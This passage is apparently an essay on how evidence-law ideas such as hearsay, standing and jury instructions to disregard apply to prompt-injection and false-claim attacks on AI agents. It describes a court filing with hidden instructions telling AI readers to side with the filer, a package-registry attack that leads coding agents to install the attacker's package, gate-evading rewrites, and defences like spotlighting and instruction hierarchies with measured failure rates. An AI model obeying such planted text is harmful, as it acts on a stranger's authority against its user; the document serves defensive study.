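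The drafters considered a mild version of this problem. Rule 803(5), the exception for a witness's old notes, applies only if the witness no longer remembers well enough to testify fully. The drafters admitted that a bad memory does not make the notes more accurate. They kept the condition because without it, lawyers and claims adjusters would have more reason to prepare statements carefully for use in court.

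Legal philosophers discuss a related property called sensitivity: a finding is sensitive if the court would not have made it had it been false. *Safety vs. Sensitivity* (2018) argues that sensitivity has little effect on the value of legal evidence and does not explain legal doctrine. It defends the importance of safety instead, where a finding is safe if it could not easily have been false. A belief based on the scripted licence page does badly on both counts. The reader would hold it even if the licence had lapsed, and even if the licence is current, the belief could easily have been wrong.

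### O'Keefe on evidence law and AI debate

In *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, made an early comparison between these rules and a problem in AI alignment. In AI safety by debate, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question and a human decides who wins. The hope is that a person can judge the debate even when the question is too hard for them to answer alone, but a debater could win with a persuasive but misleading argument.

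O'Keefe points out that trials have a similar structure, with high stakes, two opposed sides and a human who settles the factual dispute. Courts also have long experience with arguments that mislead fact-finders, including appeals to a person's character and second-hand statements. O'Keefe suggests that developers could train AI debaters not to make such arguments, or that a mediator could screen them out before the human judge sees them. The mediator would be doing the trial judge's job under Rule 104. The proposal covers what a debater may say to a person, but not what an agent may do after reading an email.

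A commenter on the post asked why anyone should think the rules had evolved towards truth in particular, when a legal system has many purposes. O'Keefe, who evidently wrote the reply, said that truth is the rules' stated goal, and that this goal explains both the low bar for relevance and most of the exclusions, which compensate for humans' "imperfect Bayesianism". O'Keefe conceded that some legal rules serve other purposes, which makes them poor models for a procedure meant only to find the truth. The privilege for conversations between lawyers and clients protects that relationship, even when that makes the truth harder to find, and the privileges for spouses protect marriages. Outside evidence law, the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much.

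The imperfect-Bayesianism explanation justifies exclusion by the particular mistakes human jurors make. If that is the justification, the value of exclusion for a language model depends on which mistakes the model makes, though the exchange does not pursue this consequence for agents. The case for exclusion could be stronger or weaker for models than for people. Models have difficulty judging from a text's source how much authority it deserves, which suggests that the case is stronger for them, for now.

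Debates and trials also both have an opponent. Under Rule 103, a party can generally complain on appeal that the judge wrongly admitted evidence only if it objected at the time, so the system relies heavily on the other side to notice and raise problems. When an agent opens an email, no opponent is there to object.

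## Is an injected instruction hearsay, and is a false claim?

An injected instruction is usually not hearsay, because hearsay covers only assertions, and a bare command such as "Send the money" is normally not an assertion. The rule does cover a claim such as "The supplier's account has changed" if a party offers it to prove that the account changed. The hearsay rule therefore fits false claims much better than it fits instruction injection, the best-known attack on agents.

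### Commands and assertions

Under the drafters' note to *Rule 801* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one". For commands, courts often check whether the words could be true or false. In *State v. Spradlin* (2025), a domestic violence case, a deputy testified that he had heard a grandmother tell a boy not to speak to him. The Ohio Court of Appeals held that this was not hearsay because nobody can prove a directive true or false. An Idaho case, *State v. McDonald*, contrasts an officer's instruction "watch this pen" with the statement "her coat was red", which could be false.

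In *Assertion and Hearsay*, federal magistrate judge Richard Lloret (2021) argues that anyone who asserts something invites the question "how do you know that?" and commits to answering it. A listener can infer from "Do your homework!" that the speaker wants the homework done, and probably that it isn't done yet, but the speaker isn't asking the listener to accept either fact on their word. Cross-examination is largely a way of pressing the "how do you know" question, so it is of little use when the words are a pure command.

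Some courts consider whether the person giving an instruction meant to assert a fact. In *State v. Kutz* (2003), a woman had told her mother, "If I am not home in a half hour come looking for me." Prosecutors used this to explain why the mother went looking, which is not a hearsay use, and also to suggest that the woman feared the defendant. The Wisconsin appeals court saw no logical reason why the form of a sentence should settle whether the speaker meant to assert a fact. It gave the example of an airport inspector who says "go on through" after scanning a passenger, and may well mean that the passenger has no gun. Under *Kutz*, an instruction contains an assertion if the speaker intended to express a fact through it, and whoever objects to the evidence has to show that intention. The trial judge should therefore have decided what assertion, if any, the woman's instruction implied before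 prosecutors used it to show her fear.

Other courts disagree. Michigan Courts' *Hearsay*, a guide for judges, says that an implied assertion cannot be hearsay, and the federal cases that *Kutz* reviews take several approaches.

This disagreement matters for agents because a planted line can easily be both a command and a factual claim. "Pay the balance to our new account" is a command, but it also implies that the supplier has a new account, and its author surely wants the reader to believe that. A gate that sorted text into commands and facts would have to classify this line as one or the other, and an attacker could rewrite a command as a statement of fact, or the reverse, in a few seconds.

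### Why a stranger's command is not weak evidence

A gate that copied the hearsay rule literally would screen out factual claims by people who can't be cross-examined, but let commands through. That works in a courtroom, because jurors who hear that someone gave an order won't obey it. An agent might, so the gate would admit the most dangerous text.

Treating an injected command as weak evidence, and giving it little weight, is a better approach, but it addresses the source's reliability rather than its lack of authority. Evidence gets stronger as its source gets more reliable. Suppose the supplier in the invoice example has sent two hundred accurate invoices, and a digital signature proves that this email is genuine. Those are excellent reasons to believe that the user owes $840, but no reason to make the second payment that the email requests, because even an honest supplier has no right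 to decide how the user spends money.

The user's own command to "pay the invoice" needs no corroboration, because it isn't a report about anything. In terms of Bayes' rule, a command gives the agent no claim whose odds it should revise, except perhaps that the sender wants the money. A stranger's command lacks authority, however reliable the stranger is.

Under Rule 801, a party's opponent can use statements by people the party authorized to speak on a subject, but such a statement "does not by itself establish the declarant's authority". At least part of the proof must come from elsewhere. A gate needs a similar rule, because an attacker can plant the words "the user has already approved this".

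### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

In August 2026, a Connecticut judge had to decide what was wrong with an injected instruction in a court filing. The judge did not treat the instruction as bad evidence.

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On July 24, he filed a motion for default with a message in tiny white type at the top and bottom (Lee and Wood, 2026, *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*). The message instructed any AI model reading the document to agree with the document and to correct a clerk's earlier denial of a default. A second filing contained a shorter version.

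Judge Walter Spader noticed strange white space on a printout. On July 31 the court called a hearing and warned the parties about concealing text. Elliott hid more text on August 3 and 4, including a greeting and a link to a horror video, according to QLS Proctor's *Self rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026). Elliott said the instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were jokes. The judge did not find this credible.

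The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction affected nothing. Spader imposed a sanction anyway, reasoning that the attempt itself was wrong. Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the ruling at length. Spader reasoned that a filing is a communication to the court and the opposing party, and both should be able to trust that what they see is what the filer wrote. Spader compared a hidden instruction to an ex parte communication, which is a private message from one side to the decision-maker that the other side cannot see or answer. Spader also compared it to a party arranging for an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror, as quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

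This reasoning would apply equally if Elliott's motion had been entirely correct. Spader also said the technique aims to get a system to treat the filer's instruction "as though it had come from the system's operator". That is a problem of authority, though the ruling doesn't use the word in this sense.

Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI in court filings only that June, but it requires filers to verify the output of AI tools, and Elliott had tampered with the input. Spader therefore relied on older grounds. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, list them as the good-faith certification that accompanies a filing, the duty of candor, and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. They believe the ruling is the first in the United States to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court. The ruling cites as an example a Brazilian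 case from May, in which the labour court did use AI and its system flagged a similar passage before the model processed it. That court fined the two lawyers responsible 10% of the amount in dispute.

The lawsuit continues, but Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now file on paper, in person. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct, although Elliott told 404 Media that a clerk who scans a paper filing could still capture faint text.

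This is a single unpublished trial-court decision about litigation misconduct, so it has limited value as precedent. The private-communication analogy also doesn't fully fit agents. Spader stressed that Elliott was free to address any AI reader "in plain, visible words" that everyone could answer. But a visible command in an email can also hijack an agent, because the user may never open the email. A gate that checked only for hidden text would miss that command. A designer could fix the analogy by treating everything the agent reads and the user doesn't as private, but that would cover almost all of the agent's input.

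### A false claim in a package registry

The attack in Louck, Dvir and Stulman's *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) is a premise attack, like the false web page about the supplier's trade licence. It involves no concealment or command.

In the paper's example, a coding agent has to add a software package to a project. It searches a public registry and finds two packages that do the same job. The registry's own fields show that connreef was updated in August 2026 and gets about 4.2 million downloads a week, while poolwarden was last updated in June 2025 and gets 61,000. But poolwarden's publisher has added a sentence to its description, falsely claiming that poolwarden is connreef's maintained successor, that connreef "was frozen upstream", and that connreef's recent releases are only security fixes to an old branch. The agent installs poolwarden.

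The publisher wrote that sentence under its own name, in its own entry, through the normal publishing interface. If an agent relies on the sentence to conclude that connreef is frozen, the sentence fits the definition of hearsay well, because it is an out-of-court assertion whose value depends on its truth. But connreef's honest description of what it does fits the definition too. A gate that excluded all hearsay would leave the agent with little except the registry's own fields, which are a bit like business records.

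Louck and colleagues measured roughly how much harm this would do, though they were not considering hearsay. Deleting every description stopped the attack completely, but it also changed 12.7% of honest selections by one model and 21.0% by another. Most of the changes they examined in a smaller sample were for the worse.

Deciding which claims are true would be more precise, but a registry doesn't record whether a project's maintainers have privately abandoned it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr left this problem open in earlier work on manipulating AI search results. They thought that flagging such text might require determining whether it is true, and they could not say where legitimate marketing ends.

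### Origin, influence, alignment and subject

Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences in full and sorted them by the question each uses to separate good text from bad.

Some gates, including the information-flow systems CaMeL, PACT and AuthGraph, check origin, meaning whether the text or value came from a permitted source. Here the source is permitted, because package descriptions are supposed to come from a registry. A stricter gate could accept only package names that the user supplied, but it would block this task because the user asked for "one dependency" without naming it. The same problem arises with an account number that appears only in the supplier's invoice.

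Other defenses, such as AttriGuard, CausalArmor and MELON, check how strongly untrusted text influenced the action. The false sentence did cause the installation, but package descriptions are supposed to affect which package an agent picks, so strong influence is normal here.

A defence can also check alignment, which is whether the action serves the user's goal. The user wanted a package that does this job and got one.

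The last question is whether the speaker is entitled to make claims about this subject. A publisher can describe its own package, but has no special right to announce that a competitor's is dead. None of the twelve defences checks this, and neither do thirteen others that the researchers reviewed. The researchers use the four questions to organise existing work, and don't claim that a fifth is impossible.

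They call the missing property "standing". It has nothing to do with standing in the usual legal sense, which is the right to bring a lawsuit. The rule takes a speaker *s*, a subject *u* that the claim is about, a type of claim *p* and a claimed value *v*:

$$\text{admissible}(s,u,p,v) \iff s = u \ \text{ or } \ s \in \text{AUTHORITY}(p)$$

AUTHORITY(*p*) is the set of parties that the platform has designated to make claims of type *p* about others. In the false sentence, the speaker *s* is poolwarden, the subject *u* is connreef, the claim type *p* is maintenance status and the value *v* is "frozen". The speaker is not the subject, and no registry designates one publisher to report on another's maintenance, so the claim is inadmissible. The value *v* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gate can reach a verdict without knowing whether connreef is frozen.

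Louck and colleagues don't compare their rule with evidence law, but the nearest equivalent is probably the personal knowledge rule, under which a witness may testify only about what they perceived. Both rules concern the relation between a speaker and a subject, and both can exclude a true statement. But they can easily give different results. If poolwarden's publisher used to work on connreef and saw the team shut it down, the publisher has personal knowledge but no standing. A publisher has standing to describe its own package even when it lies. A witness can also establish personal knowledge through their own testimony. That would be useless in a registry, because an attacker would claim to have seen everything first-hand.

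### "Said" and "known"

The idea that a listener should keep a claim attached to its speaker is old in computer security. Several authorization logics, which are formal languages for deciding who may do what across many organizations, work this way. Louck and colleagues explain that in DKAL, a party who hears a claim learns only that the speaker said it, and needs a further rule to treat the claim as known. Binder marks every imported statement with its speaker's name. SecPAL can express rules that let a party make claims only about itself, which is close to the first half of the standing rule.

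These languages assume that each statement arrives in a structured form, often in a signed certificate that identifies the speaker, but a package description is marketing prose. Software for extracting claims from prose can recover what a sentence is about and what it claims, but usually not who wrote it. The registry already has that information, but drops it when passing the description to an agent as plain text. The practical contribution of *Standing, Not Truth* is to reconnect each claim with its author. A language model reads each description and extracts claims about other packages, and ordinary code then applies the rule.

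### What happens when the model knows who is speaking

An easier fix, which is in effect Bentham's free proof, would be to tell the agent who wrote each description and let it judge for itself.

The researchers tested this on 24 pairs of packages from four ecosystems (Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust). Each pair had three versions, in which the registry's own fields favored the honest package by a narrow, medium or wide margin, making 72 cases. They rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher, and also tested versions with warnings or deletions. The results below are for Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Without a defence, all 72 attacks succeeded against it.

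| Change to the descriptions | Successful attacks, of 72 | Honest selections changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher as the speaker | 72 | 6.2% |
| Name the publisher and add a general warning | 51 | 9.3% |
| Keep the suspect sentence inside a disclaimer | 3 | 2.8% |
| Delete the suspect sentence | 0 | 2.6% |
| Delete the whole description | 0 | 21.0% |

Naming the speaker made no difference. In one reply, the model correctly wrote that the documentation for one package "explicitly states" that its rival had been retired, but then chose the package as if the claim were known to be true.

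The disclaimer worked much better. It named the speaker, stated that nobody had verified the claim, and instructed the model not to base its choice on the claim. But in some of the three failures, the model mistook the disclaimer for an official registry warning about the honest package, which gave the attacker's claim some of the registry's credibility.

These results bear on an argument for excluding evidence that fact-finders handle badly. The model, acting as fact-finder, identified the source of a second-hand claim but still gave the claim full weight. However, this was only one small model, and it was already completely vulnerable. Naming the speaker might help a less vulnerable model.

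A valid digital signature did not help either. When the researchers attached one to the attacker's package, 69 of the 72 attacks still worked, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. A signature proves who published a package, but it does not verify what that publisher claims about the state of someone else's package.

### How well the standing gate worked

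The main tests used gemini-3.1-flash-lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b. Across 144 decisions (72 for each model), the false sentence changed the choice 131 times. In the recommended configuration, the gate checks each description for claims about other packages on the list and deletes the offending sentence before the agent decides. This stopped 130 of the 131 successful attacks. Across 348 honest selections by gpt-oss:120b, the gate removed text in only three cases and changed none of the selections.

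Most of this is due to the gate's selectivity. On 645 real pairs of npm packages and shopping listings, it flagged six, or 0.9%. At least three of those flags were correct under the rule, including one for a package whose description contains the claim that it "runs faster" than a named rival. Without the gate, the component that finds the suspect sentence acted on many more descriptions, and deletion changed 0.9% of honest selections by gpt-oss:120b and 2.6% by gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Louck and colleagues read all twelve of those changes and judged four worse, six neutral and two better.

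These averages understate the loss to publishers whose text is deleted. When the software deleted anything in the ungated test, only 28% to 42% of the description survived. About half of the deleted passages the researchers inspected were publishers' claims about themselves, which the software should have left alone.

The researchers also tried to beat the gate, using an AI attacker that knew how it worked. The attacker wrote 30 templates, and 27 got past the checks every time, but the 29 that were tested changed only 6 of 348 decisions. The wording that escaped detection was mostly too vague to persuade. Another rewrite, which the researchers call "hearsay", attributed the false claim to an anonymous third party. It kept 94% of the claim's persuasive force, but the gate caught it in all 72 cases because the publisher was still making the claim. Courts treat hearsay within hearsay in much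 the same way, since an extra speaker doesn't cure a defect in the chain.

Results were more mixed across thirteen other models, where the attack succeeded in 50.7% of 840 decisions, ranging from none for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for mistral-nemo. Deleting the suspect sentence stopped all but 10.3% of the successful attacks. The researchers had predicted that some would survive the deletion on at most one model, but they survived on seven. Some of these remaining cases probably weren't caused by the attack, since some models picked the attacker's package even when its whole description was removed. In a separate test where agents had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never installed the attacker's package in 72 attempts, while Claude Opus 5 tried to 43 times. Newer or larger models were not consistently safer.

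The attack is also much weaker when the agent can look up the answer. In shopping tasks where the user wanted the item with the best displayed rating, false claims changed at most 6.8% of decisions. They changed decisions far more often in 90 scenarios about discontinued products, where listings have no field showing that a product is discontinued. The gate flagged 89 of those 90. Louck and colleagues describe the scenarios as another group's work, but their reference list credits the source paper to the same three people, so the test is less independent than that description suggests.

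All the attacks were artificial, because finding real ones would require knowing which published claims are false. The extraction step is also unreliable. A second model flagged real descriptions at a similar rate, but of the eight pairs that at least one model flagged, both flagged only two. The gate can also make mistakes with names, such as when it finds the word "limit" inside the name of an unrelated package.

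### What the standing rule lets through

The rule doesn't cover two published attacks. ToolHijacker manipulates an agent's choice of tool through the attacker's description of its own tool. Because the attacker is describing something it owns, the rule admits the claim even if it is false. The one attack out of 131 that survived did so for the same reason, since a second sentence in it made a claim about the attacker's own package. Criteria Attack plants criteria for making the decision, such as what counts as a good option. These criteria aren't about any of the options, so the gate has no subject whose owner it could look up.

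The rule can also suppress true and important claims, such as a developer's warning that another project contains a security hole. Louck and colleagues suggest that platforms put recognized security teams in AUTHORITY(*p*) for warnings of this type, which requires someone to decide which teams qualify. They acknowledge that a platform that skips this step will suppress legitimate warnings.

If a stranger's web page falsely says that the supplier's trade licence in the invoice example is current, the standing rule excludes the claim, because the stranger is neither the supplier nor the licensing authority. If the supplier's own website makes the same false claim, the rule admits it. A court would be warier of a party vouching for itself, and for a payment the user should be too. Accepting claims about licences only from the authority that issues them would exclude the supplier's claim, but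 it would also mean dropping the first half of the rule, which lets anyone speak about themselves. Package registries need that half, because the publisher is often the only one who has described the package.

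## Is it enough to tell the model to disregard untrusted text?

Telling a language model to disregard untrusted text is probably not enough. It usually weakens the text's effect without removing it, and much the same happens when a judge tells jurors to disregard something they have heard. But it is the easiest defence to set up. A developer can add a line to the system prompt saying that emails and web pages are only data, or train the model to give them less authority, and the agent can still read everything it needs. An action gate takes more work to build and blocks some legitimate actions.

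### What jurors do when a judge tells them to disregard evidence

When a witness says something the jury should not hear, the judge can tell the jurors to ignore it, and American courts presume that they do. Temple Law's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* traces this presumption to 1880 and describes an exception from *Bruton v. United States* (1968). The Supreme Court held in that case that the risk of jurors not following the instruction is too great when they hear an incriminating statement by a codefendant who does not testify. Many judges have doubted the presumption more generally, including Justice Robert Jackson, who called it "unmitigated fiction" in 1949.

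Psychologists have tested the presumption on mock jurors, who read or listen to an invented trial and give a verdict. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and a small but consistent effect remained when the judge told jurors to ignore it. For evidence that favored the prosecution, this remaining effect was larger when the judge gave no reason for the instruction or said that the evidence was illegally obtained, and smaller when the judge said that it was unreliable or irrelevant.

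How well people disregard evidence can depend a lot on why they are told to. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers in which college students read about a murder case with weak evidence. Without a wiretap recording of the defendant, 24% voted to convict. When the judge admitted the recording, 79% did. When the judge told the students to ignore it because the police had no warrant, 55% voted to convict, so the instruction removed less than half of the recording's effect. When the judge told them to ignore it because it was too inaudible to rely on, 24% voted to convict, the same as without the recording.

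The students found it easy to ignore unreliable evidence, but much harder to ignore evidence that was probably accurate but that they had no right to use. A planted command is like the second kind of evidence, because the trouble with it is that its writer has no authority to instruct the agent. This is a problem for anyone hoping to control an agent by telling it what to disregard.

Even learning that information is false does not always undo its effect, because people have already drawn conclusions from it. In another study that Wistrich and colleagues describe, students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale of one to ten. The average was 9.33 among students who had heard nothing bad about her and 6.58 among those who had heard a negative story. When the storyteller then said the story was about somebody else, the average was only 8.09.

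### Sklansky's defence of the instructions

Some studies don't match these results. In one from the 1950s, mock juries awarded an injured passenger $33,000 on average if the driver was uninsured and $37,000 if he was insured. When the judge told juries to disregard the driver's insurance, the average rose to $46,000, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to it. In a 1995 study, giving a legal reason for ignoring a previous conviction made jurors less likely to ignore it.

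In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), law professor David Sklansky collected 33 published studies and found that evidentiary instructions to juries sometimes work, sometimes fail and sometimes backfire. He argues that lawyers and psychologists have been far too ready to conclude from this that the instructions are useless.

His main complaint is that several studies compared jurors who were told to disregard evidence with jurors who never heard it. That comparison can show that the instruction works imperfectly, but not whether it helps at all. To find that out, researchers should compare jurors who heard the evidence and received the instruction with jurors who heard it and received none. The wiretap experiment included both comparisons, so it can show a partial effect.

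Sklansky also notes that most mock jurors never deliberate, although jurors who deliberate seem to follow instructions better and remind each other to set evidence aside. Some studies used instructions that made little sense. In one, the judge told jurors to use a defendant's record only to help decide who had robbed the bank, which permits the inference the rule is supposed to prevent. Other researchers reported that instructions had no effect because they found no statistically significant one, but their samples may have been too small to detect it. Sklansky concludes that the instructions probably work, though imperfectly, and better in some conditions than others.

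More recent evidence is inconclusive. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, gave 624 people a case about a shooting in a bar. The standard instruction to ignore the defendant's old conviction made no significant difference, but neither did the conviction itself, so there was little for the instruction to correct. They also tried adding four things to the instruction: a reason for the exclusion, a lawyer's suggestion that the other side had a bad motive for raising the conviction, a promise at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence, and a request for advice to future jurors. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the standard instruction alone as with all four additions. That result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance which way the difference will go, and there was no significant difference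 when all the groups were compared together.

### Judges have the same difficulty

Judges might do better, since they have legal training and regularly see evidence they must not use. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at training conferences.

In one case, a consultant claims that, over breakfast, a film studio promised him a producer's credit. His only evidence is a vague letter and the testimony of a waitress who thinks she overheard the conversation. Some of the judges also read an extract from a recording in which the consultant admits to his lawyer that he was too nervous to ask for the credit. These judges had to rule on whether the recording was privileged before deciding the case.

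Among judges who never saw the extract, 25 of 45 (56%) found for the consultant, compared with only 7 of 24 (29%) among those who read it and ruled it privileged. Another 12 judges ordered the consultant to hand over the recording, and 3 of them (25%) found for him. Ruling the recording privileged therefore made little visible difference to the verdict, although these groups are small. In *Standing, Not Truth*, a model similarly relied on a claim in a package description after correctly identifying it as the publisher's own.

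The judges did succeed in two of the seven scenarios. One involved a confession that the police obtained after the suspect had asked for a lawyer. In the other, a police officer smelled what may have been methamphetamine near a parked car. When judges were asked for a warrant before any search, 24% said there was enough reason to grant one. When other judges were told that the officer had already searched the car and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, 28% ruled that the officer had had enough reason to search. The small gap is surprising because psychologists find hindsight bias almost everywhere they look for it. But the experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points, so it is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

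Sklansky's complaint about comparisons also applies to the research on judges. In most of the scenarios, Wistrich and colleagues compared judges who saw the forbidden information with judges who did not. Their results show that judges don't fully disregard such information, but they don't show that judges give it full weight.

### Marking untrusted text and training a ranking

Developers have two main ways to tell a model which text to disregard, and many systems use both. They can mark the text in the prompt, or train the model to treat some sources as having less authority than others.

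Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, marks untrusted text so the model can recognize it. The simplest version puts markers before and after the text and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers may be able to imitate them, so another version puts a special character between all the words to mark the text throughout. The most drastic version encodes the whole text in a form that looks like gibberish to a person but that a capable model can still read.

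Marking untrusted text works only if the model acts on the labels, and it may still follow a planted instruction even when the software has labeled every word correctly. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) makes this point about StruQ, an earlier method that uses reserved symbols to separate instructions from data. A model that wasn't trained on those symbols can't be expected to follow them.

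In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a web page or tool result. They wrote artificial examples in which instructions at different levels conflict, and trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. A judge asks something similar of jurors when telling them to disregard inadmissible evidence they have heard. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, so the model has to order ten pairs of levels correctly.

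SecAlign, also from 2024, trains the model on pairs of answers. Each training example has an instruction planted in the data, one answer that does what the user asked, and one that obeys the planted instruction. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. This makes the model less likely to obey planted text, but doesn't guarantee that it never will.

The original tests of these methods reported large improvements, on models that are now long out of date. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) credits the 2024 hierarchy training with making models more robust to conflicting instructions, and lists at least four benchmarks built since then to test how well models follow the hierarchy. But according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), evaluations of commercial models in 2024 and 2025 found the hierarchy brittle, and models sometimes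 gave a lower-ranked request more weight than the instruction that should override it. Companies still rely on the hierarchy, and the same paper notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a chain of command among sources. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for training frontier models to follow the hierarchy, which suggests that developers do not consider the problem solved.

Even these evaluations may be weak evidence of how agents behave. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, one of the broader tests, gives the model prewritten tool calls and results, so the model never chooses a tool in a working environment. A harder question is how a trained defence performs against an attacker who has studied it.

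A ranking of instructions is also limited because it applies only when instructions conflict. A model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still pay an attacker who had swapped the account number on the supplier's invoice, or believe a web page's false claim about the supplier's licence. To resist these attacks, a model would have to ignore untrusted commands and also limit how far untrusted information affects its choices.

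### An audit of what the label changes

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disregard untrusted text. In its running example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The agent's context includes a trusted directory entry, an out-of-date record in its memory, and an untrusted note that names other recipients. Even if the agent picks the right address, the note may have nearly changed its choice. The researchers examined the choice of tool and the value of each argument separately, because authority can differ between them. For example, an old address is no reason not to send an email, but it competes directly with the correct recipient.

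The study used 450 tasks, each asking for a single next action. Of these, 250 were written for the study and 200 were adapted from two existing benchmarks. The study examined one tool and two argument values per task, for a total of 1,350 targets.

The main experiment starts with a prompt that contains enough trusted information to determine the right action and a policy stating which sources may decide it. The researchers then add one sentence that either supports the right action or competes with it. In one task, the right action is to exchange some items, and the competing sentence says to cancel the order. A label marks the sentence's source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. Since the wording and position stay the same, any difference in results between the two versions comes from the label.

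To detect influence that stops short of changing the action, the researchers measured how strongly the model favored the right answer. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If $q_t$ is the probability it gives to the correct token at position $t$, after the correct tokens before it, the score for an answer of $m$ tokens is

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

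which adds up the logarithms of the odds on each correct token. A competing sentence lowered this score by 2.079 on average when the label said "trusted" and by 1.098 when it said "untrusted". For an answer of one token, that is like dividing the odds on the right answer by about 8 and by about 3. A model that fully disregarded the untrusted sentence would divide them by 1. The label therefore removed roughly half of the sentence's effect on the score.

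The researchers then let five models choose actions. Switching the label changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases with a competing sentence and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. The 5.4% measures how often the label made a difference, not how often the models failed, and most of the changes were improvements. Changing the label of a competing sentence from trusted to untrusted corrected the action in 4.0% of cases and made it wrong in 1.2%.

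The error rates show more directly what the untrusted sentence did:

| Model | Errors with no added sentence | Errors with a competing sentence marked trusted | Errors with the same sentence marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% |
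| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% |

Overall, the untrusted sentence raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%, about half as much as the trusted one did. But the label's effect varied greatly between models. It almost eliminated the problem for Llama and did nearly nothing for Qwen3-30B, whose error rate tripled with either label. The figures for trusted sentences are also hard to interpret, because a model choosing between two trusted sources isn't clearly wrong to follow either.

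These results already include the benefit of telling the model which sources count. With an untrusted competing sentence, the overall error rate was 14.9% without the policy in the prompt and 9.5% with it. About two thirds of that improvement came from Mistral, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek did not improve.

### When the trusted information goes missing

A model that acts correctly can still depend on untrusted text, because trusted information in the same prompt may outweigh that text. Liao and colleagues tested this by removing pieces of trusted information, as might happen when a directory lookup fails.

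In one task, an airline passenger has authorized two bags, but an old preference on file is for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. Without the authorization, it chose four, and with both the authorization and the old preference removed, it chose two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% across four models. Some of the shortened prompts lacked the information needed to determine the right answer, so asking the user might have been the best response. Still, an agent that passes every test with complete information could fail this way when a broken tool leaves some of that information out.

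The researchers also scored the right answer with every combination of the eight pieces of context in each task to find out which combinations mattered. They learned little about authority in particular. Combinations that included unauthorized competing claims seemed to matter more than chance would predict, but the effect reversed when the researchers compared those claims with other competing claims that played the same role.

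The audit has important limits. Its main experiments used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and none is close to the best current systems. Its labels were words in the prompt, whereas a real agent may have to infer a source from the tool that returned the text. The researchers wrote or adapted every task to contain a conflict, so the rates don't estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use. Deciding which pieces of context lack authority also takes some judgement. When outside annotators relabelled a sample, their consensus matched 78.9% of the researchers' original labels. On the other hand, an attacker would make the competing sentences as persuasive as possible, which the researchers didn't try to do.

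### Running the model again without the text

Information that jurors or models have taken in tends to have some effect on their decisions even after a clear instruction not to use it. That is a reason to keep the information out, as Rule 103(d) requires courts to do with inadmissible evidence where practicable. Liao and colleagues do not compare their models with jurors, however, and the causes may differ. Psychologists explain jurors' failure to disregard evidence partly by reactance, a tendency to resist being told what to do, and there is little reason to suppose that a model resents an instruction.

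The case against relying on instructions alone is stronger for agents, because an attacker can keep trying. If each planted email has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Sklansky's defence of imperfect instructions is persuasive for a trial, where a witness usually blurts something out once and by accident, but much less so for a mailbox that anyone can write to.

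Models and jurors differ in how the damage can be repaired. Developers can retrain a model on the cases it got wrong and measure whether it has improved. They can also delete the untrusted text and run the same model again, and nothing from the first reading will remain unless the agent saved it somewhere. Jurors can't unhear testimony, so a court that wants a decision free of it has to declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors, which Sandberg and colleagues say courts are extremely hesitant to do because of the cost.

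Running the model again without the untrusted text helps only if the agent can do the task without it. The invoice assistant can't, because it needs the amount and the account number from the same email. A designer needs a way to take those details from the email while a model that has never read it decides which tools to call.

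## How do information-flow systems keep untrusted text from deciding an action?

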